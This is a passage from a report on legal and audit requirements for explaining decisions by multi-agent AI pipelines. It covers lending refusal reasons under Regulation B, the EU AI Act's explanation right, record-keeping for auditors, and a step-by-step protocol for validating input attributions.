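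In lending, the law requires reasons whether or not they improve anyone's decisions. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Under section 1002.9, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

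Suppose a risk agent gives an applicant a score of 0.31, and the final agent refuses anyone below 0.5. The final agent's explanation is "low score from the risk agent". This is true, but it cites only another agent's output, so the applicant can't tell what to correct or improve. The bank then changes one factor at a time and reruns the pipeline. Replacing her late payments with punctual ones raises the score to 0.58, while no other single change raises it above 0.4. The refusal notice should therefore cite her late payments.

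The official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, contains several rules that matter for pipelines. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons for a refusal to describe factors that the lender actually considered, even if their relevance is not obvious to the applicant. The lender may not leave out any principal factor. A lender that bought a credit score does not meet this duty by listing only the main factors behind that score.

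The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with a person's judgement. If an applicant failed at one stage, the reasons must come from that stage. If her score fell in a grey area and a person then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. A language-model agent that reviews borderline cases is neither a traditional scoring system nor a person, but a bank would be unwise to assume that the agent's part in the decision needs no explanation.

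No single method of choosing the reasons is compulsory. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points with an average. One uses applicants who just passed, and the other uses all applicants. For the applicant with 40 points, they could give different results:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
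|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method and payment history under the second. For a system that only adds up points, each shortfall is also a Shapley value with the sign reversed. If $g_i(x_i)$ is the number of points for factor $i$ and $\bar g_i$ is the average in the comparison group, then

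$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i.$$

The regulation therefore accepts two different baselines. Even with a fully transparent points table, which factor matters most depends on the comparison group chosen.

The notice doesn't need to include numbers. The lender can list "length of residence" without stating that the period was too short. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender has to rank the factors to choose the principal reasons, so it needs some form of attribution.

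The reason for a refusal is not always an input factor. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent resident. He had good credit and enough income, but the bank refused him because it could not establish that his income would continue. The journal answers that giving "insufficient income" as the reason would be inaccurate, and so would "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason. It suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

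Re-running the full pipeline with permanent residency instead would probably reverse this refusal, so the attribution would point to the applicant's residency status. The bank's stated reason is a conclusion that an agent drew from that status. A bank needs both, because the conclusion belongs in the notice and the attribution shows which fact to examine for discrimination.

The duty to give reasons still applies in 2026, although other parts of the regulation have changed. In April, the CFPB removed liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. The summary of the amendment in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the rules on reasons. In May, a second rule removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. This reporting requirement is separate from what lenders must tell applicants.

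The CFPB has also withdrawn two circulars on AI, from 2022 and 2023, that explained how the duty applies to complex algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* records that both ended on 12 May 2025. One had warned lenders not to use the CFPB's sample reasons if they did not match the real ones. The withdrawal removed this interpretation, but the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons.

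According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the amended rules still treat a neutral criterion as discriminatory if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. An attribution can show that a donation to a church affected a loan decision, but not what the lender intended.

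States can require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes. For a pipeline, that data could include records an agent looked up during the run. The bank could get a full list of the data from a complete trace, but not from an attribution score.

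### Explanations under European law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a human made the final decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the pipeline's recommendation.

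The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. In medicine, the annex includes emergency patient triage, but most medical software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. The annex doesn't list the selection of companies for a financial audit.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the rest. It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed too. It is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, which suggests that its original date still stands, but it depends on classification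 rules in the postponed chapter. A bank would be safest to prepare explanations now, while an applicant may struggle to enforce the right before December 2027.

European applicants can already use data protection law to get an explanation of a fully automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to obtain the result from her personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough.

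The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A full re-run with the changed data can show this directly. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

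Neither Article 86 nor the judgment requires numerical attribution scores. A score of 0.3 for a missed payment would mean little to most applicants. But an organisation still has to find out which facts mattered before it can describe them in words, and it needs evidence in case someone challenges the description.

### Records that an auditor needs

That evidence has to come from records made during the run. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to an audit must be able to understand from its documentation what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their main conclusions. Similarly, if a pipeline recommends examining a company's revenue first, someone who has never seen the pipeline should be able to trace the recommendation back to the accounts. Slany and colleagues' system stored an explanation for each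 predictor, but these explanations did not show how much each predictor contributed to the final text.

MedROAD shows why an auditor can't rely on a description of the system to understand how it produced its alerts. The design calls for Claude to receive the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medication list, but in the version that Boulanger evaluated, Claude received only the risk score and the SHAP values. The design also requires cautious wording, but the prompt in use contained no such instruction.

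For each recommendation, the records should answer the following questions:

| Auditor's question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What were the facts? | Each input value, its source, and when an agent obtained it |
| What did each agent know? | The exact prompt and messages it received, after any shortening |
| Which system was running? | Versions of models, prompts and code, with settings and decision thresholds |
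| What did the agents look up? | Tool calls and copies of the results |
| Why does the explanation mention this fact? | A link from each sentence to a factor, and from the factor to its source |
| How did the organisation choose the main reasons? | The baseline, the altered cases, and all results from repeated runs |
| Did a person change anything? | The recommendation before and after the change, with the person's reason |
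| What did the applicant or doctor see? | The final notice or alert |

The link from a sentence to a factor should come from the software that supplied the factor. If a language model adds the links afterwards, it may attach a plausible but wrong source to a sentence.

Organisations also have to keep these records long enough. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. A vendor can withdraw a model, so a bank that buys access to one should run its attribution tests soon after an important decision or get a contract that keeps the model available.

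### A validation protocol

The evidence suggests that an organisation should run the following tests, in this order, before it relies on input attributions. The last column shows how far researchers have tried each test on multi-agent pipelines.

| Step | What to do | Tested on a multi-agent pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the effect | Fix the output, factors, baselines and type of effect before seeing any scores | Partly; Chaughule and colleagues fixed baselines for components |
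| 2. Measure randomness | Rerun the unchanged case often enough to separate real effects from chance | Not for input-factor scores |
| 3. Plant a factor | Add a known influence, and check that the method finds it and does not report it in control copies | Only for planted mistakes by agents; tests with planted facts used single models |
| 4. Edit the messages | Change what one agent passes on, and let the later agents respond | Yes, in a simulated software company |
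| 5. Predict new changes | Use the scores to predict the result of changes to one factor and to several together | For changes to agents, but not to input factors |
| 6. Check the wording | Compare each sentence with the attribution, including words such as "rising" | Yes, with one predictor and one language model |
| 7. Test the users | Include wrong and biased recommendations, and compare decisions with and without explanations | No; the experiments used advice from a single model |
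| 8. Reconstruct a decision | Give only the records to someone who did not build the pipeline | Partly; researchers have used full traces to look for mistakes |
| 9. Repeat after changes | Run the tests again when a model, prompt or data source changes | Partly; Boulanger tested the predictor on later patients |

No published study appears to have completed the whole sequence on one pipeline. The largest gaps are in steps 3 and 5, which would provide the most direct evidence that scores for input factors are correct.

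Step 6 needs more cases than most studies have used. If reviewers find no errors in $n$ randomly chosen explanations, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of explanations are wrong therefore takes about 300 cases with no errors. Reviewers should also draw extra cases from groups where errors would do the most harm, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high.

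Step 9 matters even when the pipeline's accuracy seems stable. Boulanger trained MedROAD on earlier patients and tested it on later ones. The model ranked the later patients by risk about as well as a version adjusted to the new data, but its predicted probabilities were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with almost zero after adjustment. Attributions explain differences in those probabilities, so the attributions can change while the ranking of patients stays the same.

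The organisation should decide in advance what to do if the pipeline fails. If only the wording is at fault, it can replace the language model's text with a fixed template. If the attribution method misses planted factors or predicts the wrong results, the organisation should not use the method's scores to choose reasons for refusals. It could instead test directly how each disputed fact affects an individual applicant's result, or replace the final agent with an interpretable predictor and compare the accuracy of the two versions. If the interpretable version is as accurate, Rudin's argument applies in full, and there is little reason to keep the opaque one.
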